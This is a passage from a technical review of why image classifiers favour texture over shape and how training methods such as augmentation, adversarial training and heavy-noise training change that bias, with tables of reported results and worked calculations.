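| Cutout (blanking out a patch) | 21.4% | 76.9% | 20.3% | 71.5% |
| Sobel filter (keeps mainly edges) | 24.8% | 71.2% | 25.1% | 52.4% |
| Blur | 25.2% | 75.8% | 29.6% | 68.6% |
| Colour distortion | 25.8% | 76.9% | 33.3% | 69.9% |
| Gaussian noise | 30.7% | 75.6% | 42.2% | 67.7% |

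The alterations that raised shape bias most make surface detail less reliable without removing the outline. Blur removes fine patterns, noise covers them, and colour distortion makes it harder to recognise an object by its colour. Cutout did little or nothing for shape bias, and it can hide part of the outline, like a tight crop. With random crops, the Sobel filter raised the shape bias score mainly by reducing texture answers from 48.4% to 38.9% of images, while shape answers rose by only about one percentage point.

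Noise had the largest effect with both kinds of crop. Training with much stronger noise, which is a separate method, can increase shape bias further. Hermann and colleagues then combined the effective alterations, adding one change at a time. The last two columns give accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch and on restyled test photographs, counting only the network's best guess.

| Training (each row adds to the one above) | Shape bias | Shape answers | Texture answers | Clean accuracy | Sketches | Restyled photographs |
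|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, with random crops | 19.5% | 11.7% | 48.4% | 76.6% | 22.4% | 7.7% |
| Colour distortion | 25.8% | 15.3% | 44.2% | 76.9% | 28.1% | 9.9% |
| Blur | 30.7% | 17.2% | 38.8% | 76.8% | 29.0% | 11.1% |
| Gaussian noise | 36.1% | 20.1% | 35.5% | 75.9% | 29.8% | 12.6% |
| Crops of at least 64% of the image | 48.7% | 29.1% | 30.7% | 73.5% | 30.9% | 14.5% |
| Alterations on 75% of images | 55.2% | 33.3% | 27.1% | 72.0% | 30.4% | 15.1% |
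| Three times as many passes | 62.2% | 38.3% | 23.3% | 71.1% | 30.5% | 14.9% |

(The three cue-conflict figures for colour distortion plus blur are identical to those for noise alone in the paper's other table. This may be coincidence or a copying error.)

The final network has a real shape bias. It matches either the shape or the texture on about 62% of the images, barely above the ordinary network's 60%, so shape answers have replaced texture answers rather than the network simply failing to recognise textures. Its clean accuracy is 5.5 points lower. Geirhos and colleagues got a higher shape bias, 81%, by training only on restyled photographs, but accuracy fell by 16 points.

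Gains in accuracy on unfamiliar images aren't proportional to gains in shape bias. Colour distortion accounts for 5.7 of the 8.1 points gained on sketches, but only 6.3 of the 42.7 points gained in shape bias. The last two changes add 13.5 points of shape bias but barely change accuracy on sketches and restyled photographs. Some of the alterations evidently help with sketches in ways that shape bias doesn't measure. For instance, sketches usually have little colour, so a network that has learned to ignore colour should classify them better.

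More recently, Kim and colleagues also found that disrupting texture during training moves networks towards shape. They compared five ResNet-50s trained with such alterations against a baseline trained with random crops only. The five leaned significantly more towards shape on the cue-conflict images (p = 0.003) and on the researchers' own outline and texture images (p = 0.010).

### Training objectives and architectures

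ImageNet's labels might encourage a texture bias, since similar dog breeds are hard to tell apart without using their coats. Hermann and colleagues therefore tested networks that had learned their features without labels. They froze the convolutional layers and trained only the later layers on ImageNet's labels.

ResNet-50 had a shape bias of 21.9% after ordinary training on labelled images. It scored 32.3% after learning to predict how far each image had been rotated, and 14.4% after training with Exemplar, a method that teaches a network to give altered copies of the same image similar features. SimCLR, a newer method based on the same idea, reached 37.0%. But a network trained with labels and SimCLR's image alterations scored 40.4%, so the alterations probably explain SimCLR's result better than its objective does.

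The rotation task raised shape bias more in AlexNet, from 29.8% to 47.0%. Most of this increase came from texture answers falling from 41.2% to 24.3% of the images, while shape answers rose from 17.5% to 21.6%. Clean accuracy also fell by 12 percentage points. No objective produced a majority of shape decisions, although the labels used to train the final layers could have reintroduced some texture bias.

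Kim and colleagues got mixed results for three ResNet-50s trained with objectives similar to SimCLR's. The models' shape bias did not differ significantly from the baseline's on the cue-conflict images (p = 0.68), but it was higher on the outline and texture images (p = 0.009).

Changing the architecture made little difference either. Replacing ResNet-50's convolutions with local attention, which weights nearby positions according to their content, lowered shape bias from 23.2% to 20.2%. Three CORnet networks, designed to resemble the primate visual system, scored 14.9%, 20.3% and 36.7%. The second of these best matched measurements of brain activity and behaviour.

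Across 16 architectures trained with the same settings, those with higher clean accuracy tended to have a higher shape bias (correlation 0.66), although shape bias was well below 50% in all of them. Within ResNet-50, however, the alterations that raised shape bias usually lowered clean accuracy. The direction of the correlation therefore depends on whether the architecture or the training varies. Kim and colleagues found the same reversal on the cue-conflict images.

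The learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights, also has some effect, and higher rates produced more shape answers. Hermann and colleagues suggest that large steps make training noisier and may act a little like noise added to the images.

### Outlines blended into photographs

Blur and noise weaken texture but do not specifically reward a network for recognising outlines. Tripathi, Singh and colleagues (2023), in *Edges to Shapes to Concepts*, created training images that do. They reduced one photograph to its edges, cut a second into a 4 by 4 grid of pieces and shuffled them, and laid one picture over the other:

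new image = λ × (shuffled photograph) + (1 − λ) × (edge map)

The label belongs to the edge map. They drew λ at random with an average of 0.8, so the edges are usually faint. The shuffled photograph supplies real texture and plenty of misleading edges, and the network has to pick out the lines that form an object. (The preprint, *Robustifying Deep Vision Models Through Shape Sensitization* (2022), describes a 2 by 2 grid but gives almost identical results, so one of the two descriptions is probably a mistake.)

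Each training batch was half these blends and half ordinary photographs. Each pair of figures in the table shows the result before and after adding the blends. A lower corruption error is better.

| Network | Shape bias | Clean accuracy | Corruption error | Accuracy on edge drawings | Accuracy on silhouettes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 19.8% → 23.5% | 76.4% → 77.1% | 75.0 → 58.5 | 13.8% → 35.6% | 54.4% → 54.4% |
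| ResNet-101 | 22.4% → 26.0% | 78.0% → 78.6% | 69.8 → 53.5 | 23.9% → 45.0% | 49.4% → 61.3% |
| ResNet-152 | 21.7% → 27.9% | 78.6% → 79.0% | 67.2 → 53.0 | 20.6% → 41.9% | 56.3% → 56.9% |

The ResNets became much better at recognising edge drawings but still classified by texture in most cases where shape and texture conflicted. Because they had trained on edge maps, silhouettes are a stricter test of whether they learned about form in general, and only ResNet-101 improved clearly on those. The change in shape bias was also small for vision transformers. The largest gain was 4.8 points, which was reported for the large transformer in the paper's text but for the medium-sized one in its table.

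Tripathi and colleagues attribute the lower corruption error mainly to better encoding of shape. Their evidence is that networks with a larger share of features that respond to shape tended to be more robust, but for ResNet-50 that share rose only from 17.0% to 19.5%. They did not test blends without the edge maps. Mummadi and colleagues found that plain edge maps made networks less robust while varied blends helped, so the blending may account for much of the improvement.

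### Deformed outlines

*Shift from Texture-bias to Shape-bias* (He, Lin and colleagues, 2023) describes a training method that varies the outlines in photographs. The method extracts a photograph's edges, lays a grid over them, moves the grid points by small random amounts and bends the edges smoothly to follow. A generator network then creates a new image from the bent edges and a coarse, blurred copy of the original photograph. The classifier trains on this image with the original label.

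This raised ResNet-50's shape bias from 21.4% to 71.3%. He and colleagues argue that seeing many versions of an outline makes a network learn shape more thoroughly. This is not obvious, because randomising a cue usually makes it less useful, as restyling does to texture. Shape bias rose as the deformation increased to a moderate strength, then fell as objects began to lose their recognisable form. But the repainting also replaces the photograph's fine texture with texture the generator produces, which could account for part of the effect.

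The 71.3% is hard to compare with other scores. He and colleagues define shape bias as the number of shape answers divided by the total number of images, although their figures for standard networks match the usual score, so the formula may be a slip. More importantly, their system also redraws images at test time, without the bending. If it redrew the cue-conflict images, it could have removed much of their texture before the classifier saw them. Clean accuracy fell from 75.8% to 68.6%, but the lower figure is for redrawn test images, so it doesn't show how well the classifier handles untouched photographs.

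### Adversarial training

In adversarial training, researchers subject a network to adversarial attacks while it learns and teach it to give the correct label despite the misleading pixel changes. With θ for the network's weights, x for a photograph, y for its label and Δ for the change, the aim is

minimise over θ the average of [the largest error(θ, x + Δ, y) for any Δ no longer than ε]

The length of Δ is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all pixel values. In *The shape and simplicity biases of adversarially robust ImageNet-trained CNNs*, Chen, Agarwal and Nguyen (2020) set its limit, ε, to 3. For each photograph, the training program calculated which pixel changes would increase the network's error fastest, altered the pixels slightly in that direction, and repeated this seven times without exceeding the limit. The network then trained on the altered image.

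A hypothetical calculation shows why this suppresses fine texture. An image of 224 by 224 pixels with three colours has 150,528 values. If these run from 0 to 1, a change of length 3 spread evenly over them alters each by less than 0.008, which is practically invisible. Suppose a faint surface pattern shifts every value by 0.005. Its length is 1.9, so an attacker limited to changes of length 3 can erase it, or replace it with an equally faint, unrelated pattern from another class for a total of 2.7. Erasing an outline 600 pixels long and 2 pixels wide, with a brightness difference of 0.3, takes a change of length 18. A network that relies on the faint pattern will therefore keep making far more errors during training than one that relies on the outline.

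Many real textures have more contrast than this, but the attacker doesn't need to remove them completely. A filter that responds to rapid alternations between light and dark adds up many tiny changes, whereas a smoother filter averages them out. Chen and colleagues found that adversarial training made AlexNet's and GoogLeNet's filters much smoother, though by their measure ResNet-50's filters became slightly rougher on average. AlexNet's first layer also blocked most of the random pixel noise they added to photographs, even though it had not trained on such noise.

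| Network | Shape bias, ordinary training | Shape bias, adversarial training | Clean accuracy, ordinary training | Clean accuracy, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 26.4% | 65.3% | 56.5% | 39.8% |
| GoogLeNet | 25.1% | 65.6% | 69.8% | 43.6% |
| ResNet-50 | 22.2% | 70.4% | 76.1% | 57.9% |

All three networks switched from relying mostly on texture to relying mostly on shape, but their accuracy on clean images fell sharply. ResNet-50 lost 18 points, over three times as much as with Hermann and colleagues' full set of alterations, and its shape bias was only 8 points higher than with that set.

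Shuffling pieces of ordinary photographs gives some evidence that doesn't depend on style transfer. Chen and colleagues shuffled photographs that an ordinary ResNet-50 and an adversarially trained one had both classified correctly. The ordinary network still classified 58.0% of them correctly, and the adversarially trained one 34.5%. The adversarially trained network evidently depends more on how the parts fit together, although the artificial edges between the pieces may also confuse it more. Adversarially trained networks have a mixed record on other unfamiliar images.

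The internal features of adversarially trained networks look less shape-based than their answers. Chen and colleagues labelled each feature map by the kind of image region its responses matched most closely. After adversarial training, GoogLeNet had 34% more texture detectors and 20% fewer object detectors. The researchers then switched off feature maps one at a time and found that texture detectors also contributed to shape decisions, so what a feature map detects doesn't determine which cue the network uses it for. For example, one AlexNet feature map labelled "spiralled" helped the network recognise the shapes of clocks and cars.

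Kim and colleagues question whether adversarial training increases the use of shape. Their 12 adversarially trained ResNet-50s leaned much more towards shape than the baseline on the cue-conflict images, but the difference was not significant on the researchers' own benchmark (p = 0.49). The networks also became no better at recognising outlines or textures shown separately. Adversarial training may therefore reduce the influence of texture when the two cues conflict, without improving the recognition of shape. Kim and colleagues treat the null result as a sign that their benchmark works, because they expected adversarial training to favour neither cue, but that expectation is part of what is in dispute. Chen and colleagues did find large gains on photographs reduced to pure black and white, where ResNet-50's accuracy rose from 17.0% to 53.9%. Both results may be right, because these pictures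 keep more of an object's form than thin outlines do, and the test again included only photographs that both networks had classified correctly in their original form.

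## Training on heavily noised images

Hermann and colleagues increased ResNet-50's shape bias by adding Gaussian noise to half of the training images. Jaini and colleagues later added noise to all of them, and the noise was usually stronger than the picture. Their network reached a shape bias of 57%, or 78% when they also added noise to the test images.

The idea of training classifiers on heavily noised images came from diffusion models, which learn to generate images by restoring noisy photographs. When Jaini and colleagues used two such models as classifiers, both classified images by shape rather than texture about as consistently as people do. The models' size, their huge training sets of captioned images or their language component could also have caused this. To isolate the effect of noise, they trained a standard ResNet-50 on ImageNet's photographs and labels and changed little except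 for adding noise to the photographs.

### The recipe

Each time a photograph comes up in training, the program draws a number u between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. It then fades the photograph and adds noise:

input = α × photograph + √(1 − u) × noise, with α = √u

The noise is drawn separately for every pixel and colour channel from a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. As u falls from near 1 to near 0, the network's input changes from almost the original photograph to almost pure noise. The training target is still the photograph's ordinary label. Because u is drawn again every time, the network sees each photograph at hundreds of different strengths over a training run.

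Most other settings were standard, including random crops and mirror flips. Jaini and colleagues trained for 300 passes through ImageNet instead of the usual 90, because noise makes the task much harder. They also skipped the usual centring and rescaling of pixel values, and did not clip values that the noise pushed below black or above white.

They wanted a general result, so they did not tune any of these settings to raise the shape bias. The scores are therefore not the best of many attempts. But the paper reports only one noise schedule, so it doesn't show how shape bias depends on the strength of the noise.

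### How heavy the noise is

Pixel values run from 0 (black) to 1 (white) before the program adds the noise. The noise has variance 1 − u, which is also uniform between 0 and 1. Its standard deviation, √(1 − u), is below 0.1 only when 1 − u is below 0.01, which happens for 1% of training images.

The table compares the noise with the picture for several values of u. It assumes a photograph whose pixel values have a standard deviation of 0.25, which is plausible for normal contrast.

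| u | Photograph multiplied by | Standard deviation of noise | Noise relative to the faded photograph's contrast | Training images with less noise than this |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.995 | 0.10 | 0.4 times | 1% |
| 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.20 | 0.8 times | 4% |
| 0.75 | 0.87 | 0.50 | 2.3 times | 25% |
| 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 4 times | 50% |
| 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.87 | 7 times | 75% |
| 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.995 | 40 times | 99% |

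For this photograph, noise and picture are equally strong at u = 0.94, so the noise is stronger in about 94% of draws. A network can still learn from many of these images because averaging neighbouring pixels cancels much of the noise. This averaging preserves coarse form better than fine texture.

Jaini and colleagues used the square root in α = √u so that the noise would not completely destroy the image in most cases. The square root is optional in their code. Without it, α would be uniform between 0 and 1, and 10% of the training images would keep less than a tenth of their contrast, compared with 1% under the recipe.

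### Testing with and without noise

| ResNet-50 | Shape bias | OOD accuracy | Error consistency with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 21% | 0.56 | 0.21 |
| Trained with noise, tested without | 57% | 0.57 | 0.24 |
| Trained and tested with noise | 78% | 0.43 | 0.18 |

The last two rows differ only in the test images. The first of these uses unmodified cue-conflict images, so every detail of the texture is visible, such as the elephant skin on the cat. The network still chooses the shape category in 57% of the decisions that match either cue, so training must have produced that preference.

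In the last row, the program adds a random amount of noise to each test image, as in training. The noise hides much of the skin's fine pattern before the network processes the image, while the cat's coarse outline partly survives. The extra 21 points of shape bias therefore come from the noise's effect on the test images, not from additional learning.

A network's shape bias can rise even when it names the shape less often. Suppose it gives 570 shape answers and 430 texture answers without noise. If test noise turns 30% of the shape answers and 74% of the texture answers into answers that match neither cue, 399 shape answers and 112 texture answers remain. The shape bias rises from 57% to 78%, although the network names the shape on 171 fewer images. Jaini and colleagues do not give the actual counts, but the drop in OOD accuracy from 0.57 to 0.43 makes a loss of this kind likely.

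The third condition adds noise to the test images because a diffusion model used as a classifier does the same before trying to restore them. The result supports the claim that noise contributes to these models' shape bias. It doesn't explain their accuracy on unfamiliar, or out-of-distribution (OOD), images, though, since Imagen, the more shape-biased of the two diffusion models, has an OOD accuracy of 0.71.

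The 78% is less suitable for comparisons with other training methods because it was measured on cue-conflict images with added noise. Without added noise, the figure for the noise-trained network is 57%, slightly lower than the 62% that Hermann and colleagues reached on such images by combining several alterations. Jaini and colleagues compare the 78% with that 62% and call it substantially higher.

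Without test noise, the network's OOD accuracy is about one point higher than the ordinary network's 0.559. Two of the 17 datasets favour it almost by design. One consists of cue-conflict images, for which only the shape counts as correct, and the other contains random pixel noise similar to the noise it was trained on. Allowing for rounding, a gain of 10 to 27 points on just one dataset would produce the whole difference. The higher average is therefore weak evidence that the network became better at recognising unfamiliar images in general.

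The rise in error consistency from 0.21 to 0.24 is also small. An adversarially trained ResNet-50 in the same paper's appendix also scores 0.24, with an OOD accuracy of 0.53. Adding noise at test time lowers error consistency to 0.18, below the ordinary network's. This is expected, because random noise causes errors on images that the human observers, who saw them without the noise, did not find especially hard.

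### A second set of measurements

Jaini and colleagues' table doesn't report accuracy on clean images, but *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?* does. Gavrikov and Keuper compared 48 ResNet-50s, including a noise-trained one that is almost certainly Jaini and colleagues' network. They tested all of them with the same software and image processing, and added no noise to the noise-trained network's test images.

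In this table, higher is better in every column after shape bias. The score for corrupted images is the average accuracy over 19 kinds of corruption in ImageNet-C. The restyled photographs come from 16 broad categories, so those scores are not comparable with accuracy over 1,000 classes. The last column gives accuracy under a weak adversarial attack that can change each pixel value by at most half a step on the usual scale of 0 to 255.

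| Training | Shape bias | Clean accuracy | Corrupted images | Sketches | Restyled photographs | Adversarial attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 21% | 76.2% | 41.1% | 24.1% | 37.1% | 18.4% |
| Heavy noise | 51% | 67.2% | 44.4% | 20.0% | 47.1% | 48.3% |
| Adversarial (limit of 1) | 48% | 70.4% | 38.8% | 23.7% | 44.1% | 64.4% |
| DeepAugment and AugMix | 52% | 75.8% | 59.5% | 32.6% | 57.5% | 40.4% |
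| Restyled photographs only | 81% | 60.2% | 39.8% | 30.1% | 90.9% | 12.3% |

The shape bias of 51% is six points below the original figure, but both measurements are far above the shape bias of networks trained in the ordinary way.

Training on noised images lowered accuracy on clean images by nine points. Accuracy on ImageNet v2, a newer collection of test photographs, fell by almost the same amount, from 63.1% to 54.7%. The network was trained on almost no clean photographs, so ordinary test images differ slightly from its training data.

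Accuracy on sketches also fell, from 24.1% to 20.0%. Sketches have hardly any of an object's natural texture, so a network that had become better at using shape should have improved on them. The drop may be because sketches consist of thin lines, which heavy noise hides along with fine texture. The network did improve on restyled photographs, which keep large areas of light and dark, so it may have learned to rely on coarse form in particular.

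The gain of 3.3 points on corrupted images probably comes mostly from images corrupted with noise. Four of the 19 corruptions are kinds of pixel noise, and an average gain of 16 points on those four would account for the whole difference even with no change on the other 15. Gavrikov and Keuper also tested the networks on ten further corruptions that look different from those in ImageNet-C. On these, the noise-trained network scored 39.5% and the ordinary one 39.7%.

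Noise training helped most against the adversarial attack, raising accuracy from 18.4% to 48.3%. A network trained to classify photographs despite large random changes to every pixel is evidently also harder to mislead with tiny, carefully chosen changes. Adversarial training protected the network much better, with a similar shape bias and a smaller loss of accuracy on clean images.

Training ResNet-50 with DeepAugment and AugMix together gave it practically the same shape bias as heavy noise did, but the network kept nearly all of its clean accuracy and did much better on corrupted images and sketches. Networks with a shape bias of about 50% can therefore have very different abilities, and reaching that level doesn't require the loss of clean accuracy that heavy noise causes.

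Jaini and colleagues did not report results for an ordinary ResNet-50 trained for 300 passes, so training for more than three times as long could also have contributed to the shape bias. Tripling the number of passes added seven points to the shape bias of Hermann and colleagues' network. Gavrikov and Keuper measured smaller effects. MoCo v3, a method that learns features without labels, gave a shape bias of 30% after 100 passes, 31% after 300 and 33% after 1,000. PixMix, which blends photographs with other patterns, gave 23% after 90 passes and 26% after 180. Longer training probably explains a few points of the increase, but is unlikely to explain all 30 to 36.

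### Earlier training on noise

Researchers have long added small amounts of noise to training data to keep networks from overfitting. Training on extreme noise is more recent, and its first aim was to make networks recognise objects in noise as well as people do. Jang, McCormack and Tong tested whether such training also makes networks behave more like people in *Noise-trained deep neural networks effectively predict human vision and its neural responses* (2021), but they did not measure shape bias.

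They mixed greyscale photographs with two kinds of noise. Pixel noise is independent from one pixel to the next, like the noise in the diffusion recipe. Phase-scrambled noise has the same mix of coarse and fine detail as real photographs but no recognisable objects, and it looks like clouds. With w for the share of the photograph,

test image = w × photograph + (1 − w) × noise

Twenty people and eight standard networks sorted 800 images into 16 categories. The people saw each image for 200 milliseconds. The table shows the value of w at which half the answers were correct, so lower values mean better recognition in noise.

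| | Pixel noise | Phase-scrambled noise |
|---|---|---|
| People | 0.255 | 0.315 |
| Standard networks | 0.535 | 0.446 |

The networks needed much clearer images than people did. Seven of the eight networks also did worse with pixel noise than with cloud-like noise, whereas people did better with pixel noise. This surprised Jang and colleagues, because averaging over a small area should remove much of the pixel noise. The standard networks evidently did not combine information over areas large enough to do this.

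They then trained VGG-19, a convolutional network already trained on ImageNet, on noisy photographs from the 16 categories. Training at a single noise level improved results on noisy images but reduced accuracy on clean ones. Adding clean images to the training set largely fixed this. With this mixture, training at w = 0.2 gave the best results on noisy images. At w = 0.1, the network learned less well because the task was too hard.

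The diffusion recipe uses almost no clean images, so adding more might avoid some of its nine-point loss of clean accuracy. But this would probably also lower the shape bias, because clean images make texture useful again. The shape bias of Geirhos and colleagues' network fell from 81% to 37% when they added ordinary photographs to the restyled ones, and Hermann and colleagues' network became more shape-biased when they altered 75% of the images instead of half.

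### Whether training on one kind of noise helps with another

In an earlier study, Geirhos and colleagues found that a network trained on one distortion could match or beat people on that distortion and still do very badly on another. For example, training on one kind of pixel noise did not prepare a network for salt-and-pepper noise, which turns random pixels black or white. Such a network has adapted to the statistics of one kind of noise without becoming generally better at recognising objects in distorted images.

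The results of Jang and colleagues are more encouraging, but mixed. Training on pixel noise alone or phase-scrambled noise alone helped mainly with that kind of noise, but a network could learn to handle both by training on both. Training on Gaussian pixel noise also generalised well to salt-and-pepper noise, contrary to the earlier result. Training VGG-19 on phase-scrambled noise made it better at recognising high-pass filtered images but somewhat worse at recognising blurred ones. Training on both kinds of noise preserved the improvement on high-pass filtered images without making the network worse on blurred ones.

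Similarity between the noises can explain part of this pattern. Gaussian and salt-and-pepper noise both vary independently from pixel to pixel, so averaging over neighbouring pixels reduces either one but does little against cloud-like noise. Similarity can't explain all of it, because the earlier study found poor transfer even between two kinds of pixel noise. Jang and colleagues point out that the earlier study trained and tested networks on the same object images. Their own study also started from a network that already recognised clean photographs, and kept clean photographs in the training set. Any of these differences could matter, but neither study tests them separately.

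Jang and colleagues also tested a noise-trained network on photographs taken in real bad weather. They trained VGG-19 on all 1,000 ImageNet classes, with equal numbers of clean images, images in pixel noise and images in phase-scrambled noise. They then collected 102 photographs of vehicles in conditions such as rain, snow and fog, along with 102 clear ones. The noise-trained network did as well as the standard one on the clear photographs and significantly better on those taken in bad weather (p = 0.0013). The advantage was confined to photographs that people had rated as moderately or strongly noisy. This is good evidence that the benefit transfers to real conditions, although the test covered only eight types of vehicle and the training included two kinds of noise.

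The diffusion-noise network did no better than an ordinary ResNet-50 on Gavrikov and Keuper's ten additional corruptions. Its training images had only one kind of noise, and almost none were clean.

### A closer match to people

To compare a network with people, Jang and colleagues trained VGG-19 on clean images and on images with both kinds of noise at many strengths, down to w = 0.2. The network recognised objects in noise better than any of the 20 people. Both the network and the people did better with pixel noise than with clouds, although the network had not been trained to reproduce this pattern.

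A second experiment tested whether the same pictures were hard for people and networks. Each of the 800 photographs slowly emerged from pixel noise, and 20 people, who earned more for earlier correct answers, pressed a key as soon as they could name the object. The value of w at which people recognised each picture correlated at 0.53 with the corresponding value for the noise-trained network and at 0.24 with that for a standard one. The standard network had received the same amount of extra training on clean images, so extra training on the 16 categories does not explain the difference. Two halves of the human group correlated at 0.94, so even the noise-trained network missed much of what makes a picture hard for people.

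People also marked the parts of each picture that had helped them. When the picture was fairly clear, both networks relied on parts similar to those people had marked, but only the noise-trained network still did in heavy noise.

Finally, Jang and colleagues recorded brain activity in a scanner while people looked at 16 object images, each shown clean and in both kinds of noise. Eight people's data were usable. For each pair of the 48 pictures, they calculated how similar each visual area's responses to the two pictures were. They did the same for each layer of the networks and compared the results. In the first three layers, the two networks matched the brain about equally well. From the fourth layer on, the noise-trained network matched it better, both in early visual areas and in areas that respond to whole objects.

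Training on noise changed the network's processing from around the fourth layer onward. In a standard VGG-19, the disruption caused by noise grew from layer to layer. In the noise-trained network, the response to a picture in pixel noise became more like the response to the clean picture at each successive stage, as if the network were gradually removing the noise. The first layer's filters hardly changed, so the network learned to combine information differently in later layers rather than simply to blur its input at the start.

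These results concern people and networks looking at noisy pictures, so they don't show that noise training makes a network more human-like on other kinds of pictures. Across the 17 OOD datasets, which cover many kinds of distortion, Jaini and colleagues' network made errors that were only slightly closer to people's than the ordinary network's were.

### How much noise is needed

Newer work shows that networks learn partly different things from weak and strong noise. Jang and Tong (2025) trained people and six convolutional networks on the same noisy photographs in *Category-specific perceptual learning of robust object recognition modelled using deep neural networks*. After four sessions, people could recognise new photographs in heavier noise than before. In a second experiment, one group of 16 people trained only on animals and another only on vehicles and household objects. Each group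 improved significantly only on the kind of object it had trained on.

Standard networks trained on noisy animals became much better at recognising animals in noise, but unlike people, they also improved on the other objects. Jang and Tong then trained the networks on moderate noise first (w between 0.6 and 1), until they were about as good as untrained people. Further training on strong noise (w as low as 0.2) then improved these networks only on the kind of object in their training set, as it had with people. In VGG-19, the general benefit appeared in the lower layers and the object-specific benefit in the higher layers.

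Classifiers trained on moderately noisy images thus seem to learn to cope with noise in general, and those trained on noisier images also learn how particular kinds of objects look in noise. Whether shape bias follows the same pattern is unknown, because Jang and Tong did not measure it.

The diffusion recipe uses much stronger noise than these experiments. How visible an object is depends on the strength of the noise relative to the remaining image. On a scale from 0 to 1, Jang and colleagues' noise has a standard deviation of 1/6, so this ratio is (1 − w) / 6w. In the diffusion recipe it is √((1 − u) / u). Setting the two ratios equal gives a rough conversion between w and u. Diffusion noise also differs between the three colour channels, so a network can remove some of it by averaging the channels. The last column accounts for this.

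| w | What happens at this level | Diffusion-noise training images that are noisier | The same, after averaging colour channels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | Strongest of Jang and Tong's moderate noise | 99% | 96% |
| 0.535 | Standard networks are right half the time | 98% | 94% |
| 0.255 | People are right half the time | 81% | 58% |
| 0.2 | Strongest noise in Jang and colleagues' main training | 69% | 43% |
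| 0.1 | Training becomes too hard for VGG-19 | 31% | 13% |

The percentages are approximate because the conversion ignores clipping and contrast adjustments. Still, more than half of the images in the diffusion recipe are probably too noisy for people to name the object reliably from 16 options, and the network has to choose among 1,000 labels. The network can learn little from many of these images about fine distinctions, such as those between dog breeds, which may be another reason for its lower accuracy on clean images.

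A weaker version of the recipe might therefore give much of the shape bias with a smaller loss of accuracy, but existing comparisons don't settle this. Kim and colleagues did not include a network trained on heavy Gaussian noise among their 32 versions of ResNet-50, while *The Shape of Events* (2026) includes one noise-trained network among nine ResNet-34s. Hermann and colleagues' milder noise added 11 points of shape bias and lowered clean accuracy by one point, while the diffusion recipe added 30 to 36 points and lowered clean accuracy by nine. The two experiments differ in noise strength, the share of images that received noise and the length of training, so comparing them can't show which of the three made the difference.

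## Why noise hides texture before shape

Jaini and colleagues' training recipe adds equally strong noise to every pixel, yet it moves a network away from texture and towards shape. They explain that a photograph's fine detail, at high spatial frequencies, is much weaker than its coarse structure, at low ones. The noise is equally strong at every frequency, so it hides the fine detail first. A short calculation supports this, but it is less certain that a network that relies on low frequencies is using shape.

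### Signal and noise at each frequency

The power of an image at a spatial frequency f is the average squared strength of its waves at that frequency. In photographs, power falls steeply as frequency rises, roughly as

power of photograph = A / f^α

where A is a constant that depends on the photograph's contrast. *The Shape of Events* gives α = 2.46 for ImageNet, so doubling the frequency reduces the power 5.5-fold. Gaussian pixel noise has the same average power, N, at every frequency. It looks like fine grain, but it also contains broad, faint patches of light and dark.

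The diffusion recipe multiplies the photograph by √u and the noise by √(1 − u). Power depends on the square of strength, so

signal-to-noise ratio at f = u / (1 − u) × A / (N × f^α)

The photograph is stronger than the noise up to the frequency at which this ratio equals 1:

highest readable frequency = [u / (1 − u) × A / N]^(1/α)

The factor u / (1 − u) is 99 when u is 0.99 and 1 when u is 0.5. Lowering u from 0.99 to 0.5 therefore reduces the highest readable frequency by a factor of 99^(1/2.46), or about 6.5. The reduction is smaller when the spectrum is steeper; it would be a factor of about 10 with an exponent of 2 and 4.6 with an exponent of 3.

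The table gives the frequencies that correspond to these ratios for a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels whose pixel values have a standard deviation of 0.25. The frequencies are approximate because the calculation assumes the power law holds at all frequencies.

| u | u / (1 − u) | Highest readable frequency (waves across the image) | Length of one wave |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 99 | 57 | 4 pixels |
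| 0.90 | 9 | 22 | 10 pixels |
| 0.75 | 3 | 14 | 16 pixels |
| 0.50 | 1 | 9 | 25 pixels |
| 0.25 | 0.33 | 6 | 40 pixels |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 1.4 | 165 pixels |

At u = 0.99, the hairs of a dog's coat may still be visible. At u = 0.5, the median noise level in training, the noise is stronger than any detail with a wavelength shorter than 25 pixels, so the dog's body, head and legs appear as soft blobs.

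This limit is gradual. A network can detect a pattern somewhat weaker than the noise by combining evidence from many places in the image, and it can average the three colour channels, which raises every frequency in the table by a factor of about 1.6. But the signal-to-noise ratio falls quickly above the limit, to 0.18 at twice the highest readable frequency and 0.03 at four times.

A feature that responds to fine detail therefore passes on mostly noise for most training images, so training reduces the weight the network gives it. The weights stay the same when the network classifies clean images, which would explain why the shape bias of Jaini and colleagues' network rose even when the test images had no noise. The network could in principle learn to use texture in clean images, but few of its training images are clean.

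Random cropping works against this effect. The recipe crops each photograph before adding noise, and a crop that covers 8% of the photograph's area makes everything in it appear about 3.5 times larger than it would if the whole photograph were used. A coat with 56 waves across the full photograph then has only 16 across the training image, and stays detectable in much more noise. This may be one reason the network still classified by texture in over 40% of its decisions.

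### Blurred images and shape bias

If shape-biased models rely on low frequencies, they should be good at recognising blurred images, which contain little else. Jaini and colleagues tested this across 60 models and found a correlation of 0.59 between shape bias and accuracy on blurred images (p < 0.001). The rank correlation, which compares only the order of the models, was 0.64.

A correlation of 0.59 means one measure accounts for about 35% of the variation in the other. Some of this correlation may come from general ability. Several of the most shape-biased models learned from far more images than ImageNet contains, and such models tend to do well on many kinds of distorted images. Jaini and colleagues point out that the correlation is not evidence of a causal link, so they trained the ResNet-50 on noise. However, they did not measure which frequencies that network used.

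Differences between their two diffusion models complicate the explanation. Imagen, with a shape bias of 99%, recognised blurred images as well as people did but was poor at recognising high-pass filtered images, as expected of a model that relies on low frequencies. Stable Diffusion, with a shape bias of 93%, did much better on high-pass images. Jaini and colleagues attribute the difference partly to how they combined Imagen's results at different noise levels. Resolution may matter too, because they shrank the images to 64 by 64 pixels for Imagen, which removes frequencies above 32 waves across the image.

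A third image generator, Parti, had a shape bias of 92% and did better than Imagen on high-pass images. Parti builds an image piece by piece and is not a diffusion model. So a strong shape bias seems to require neither denoising nor an inability to use high frequencies.

### The frequencies that people and networks use

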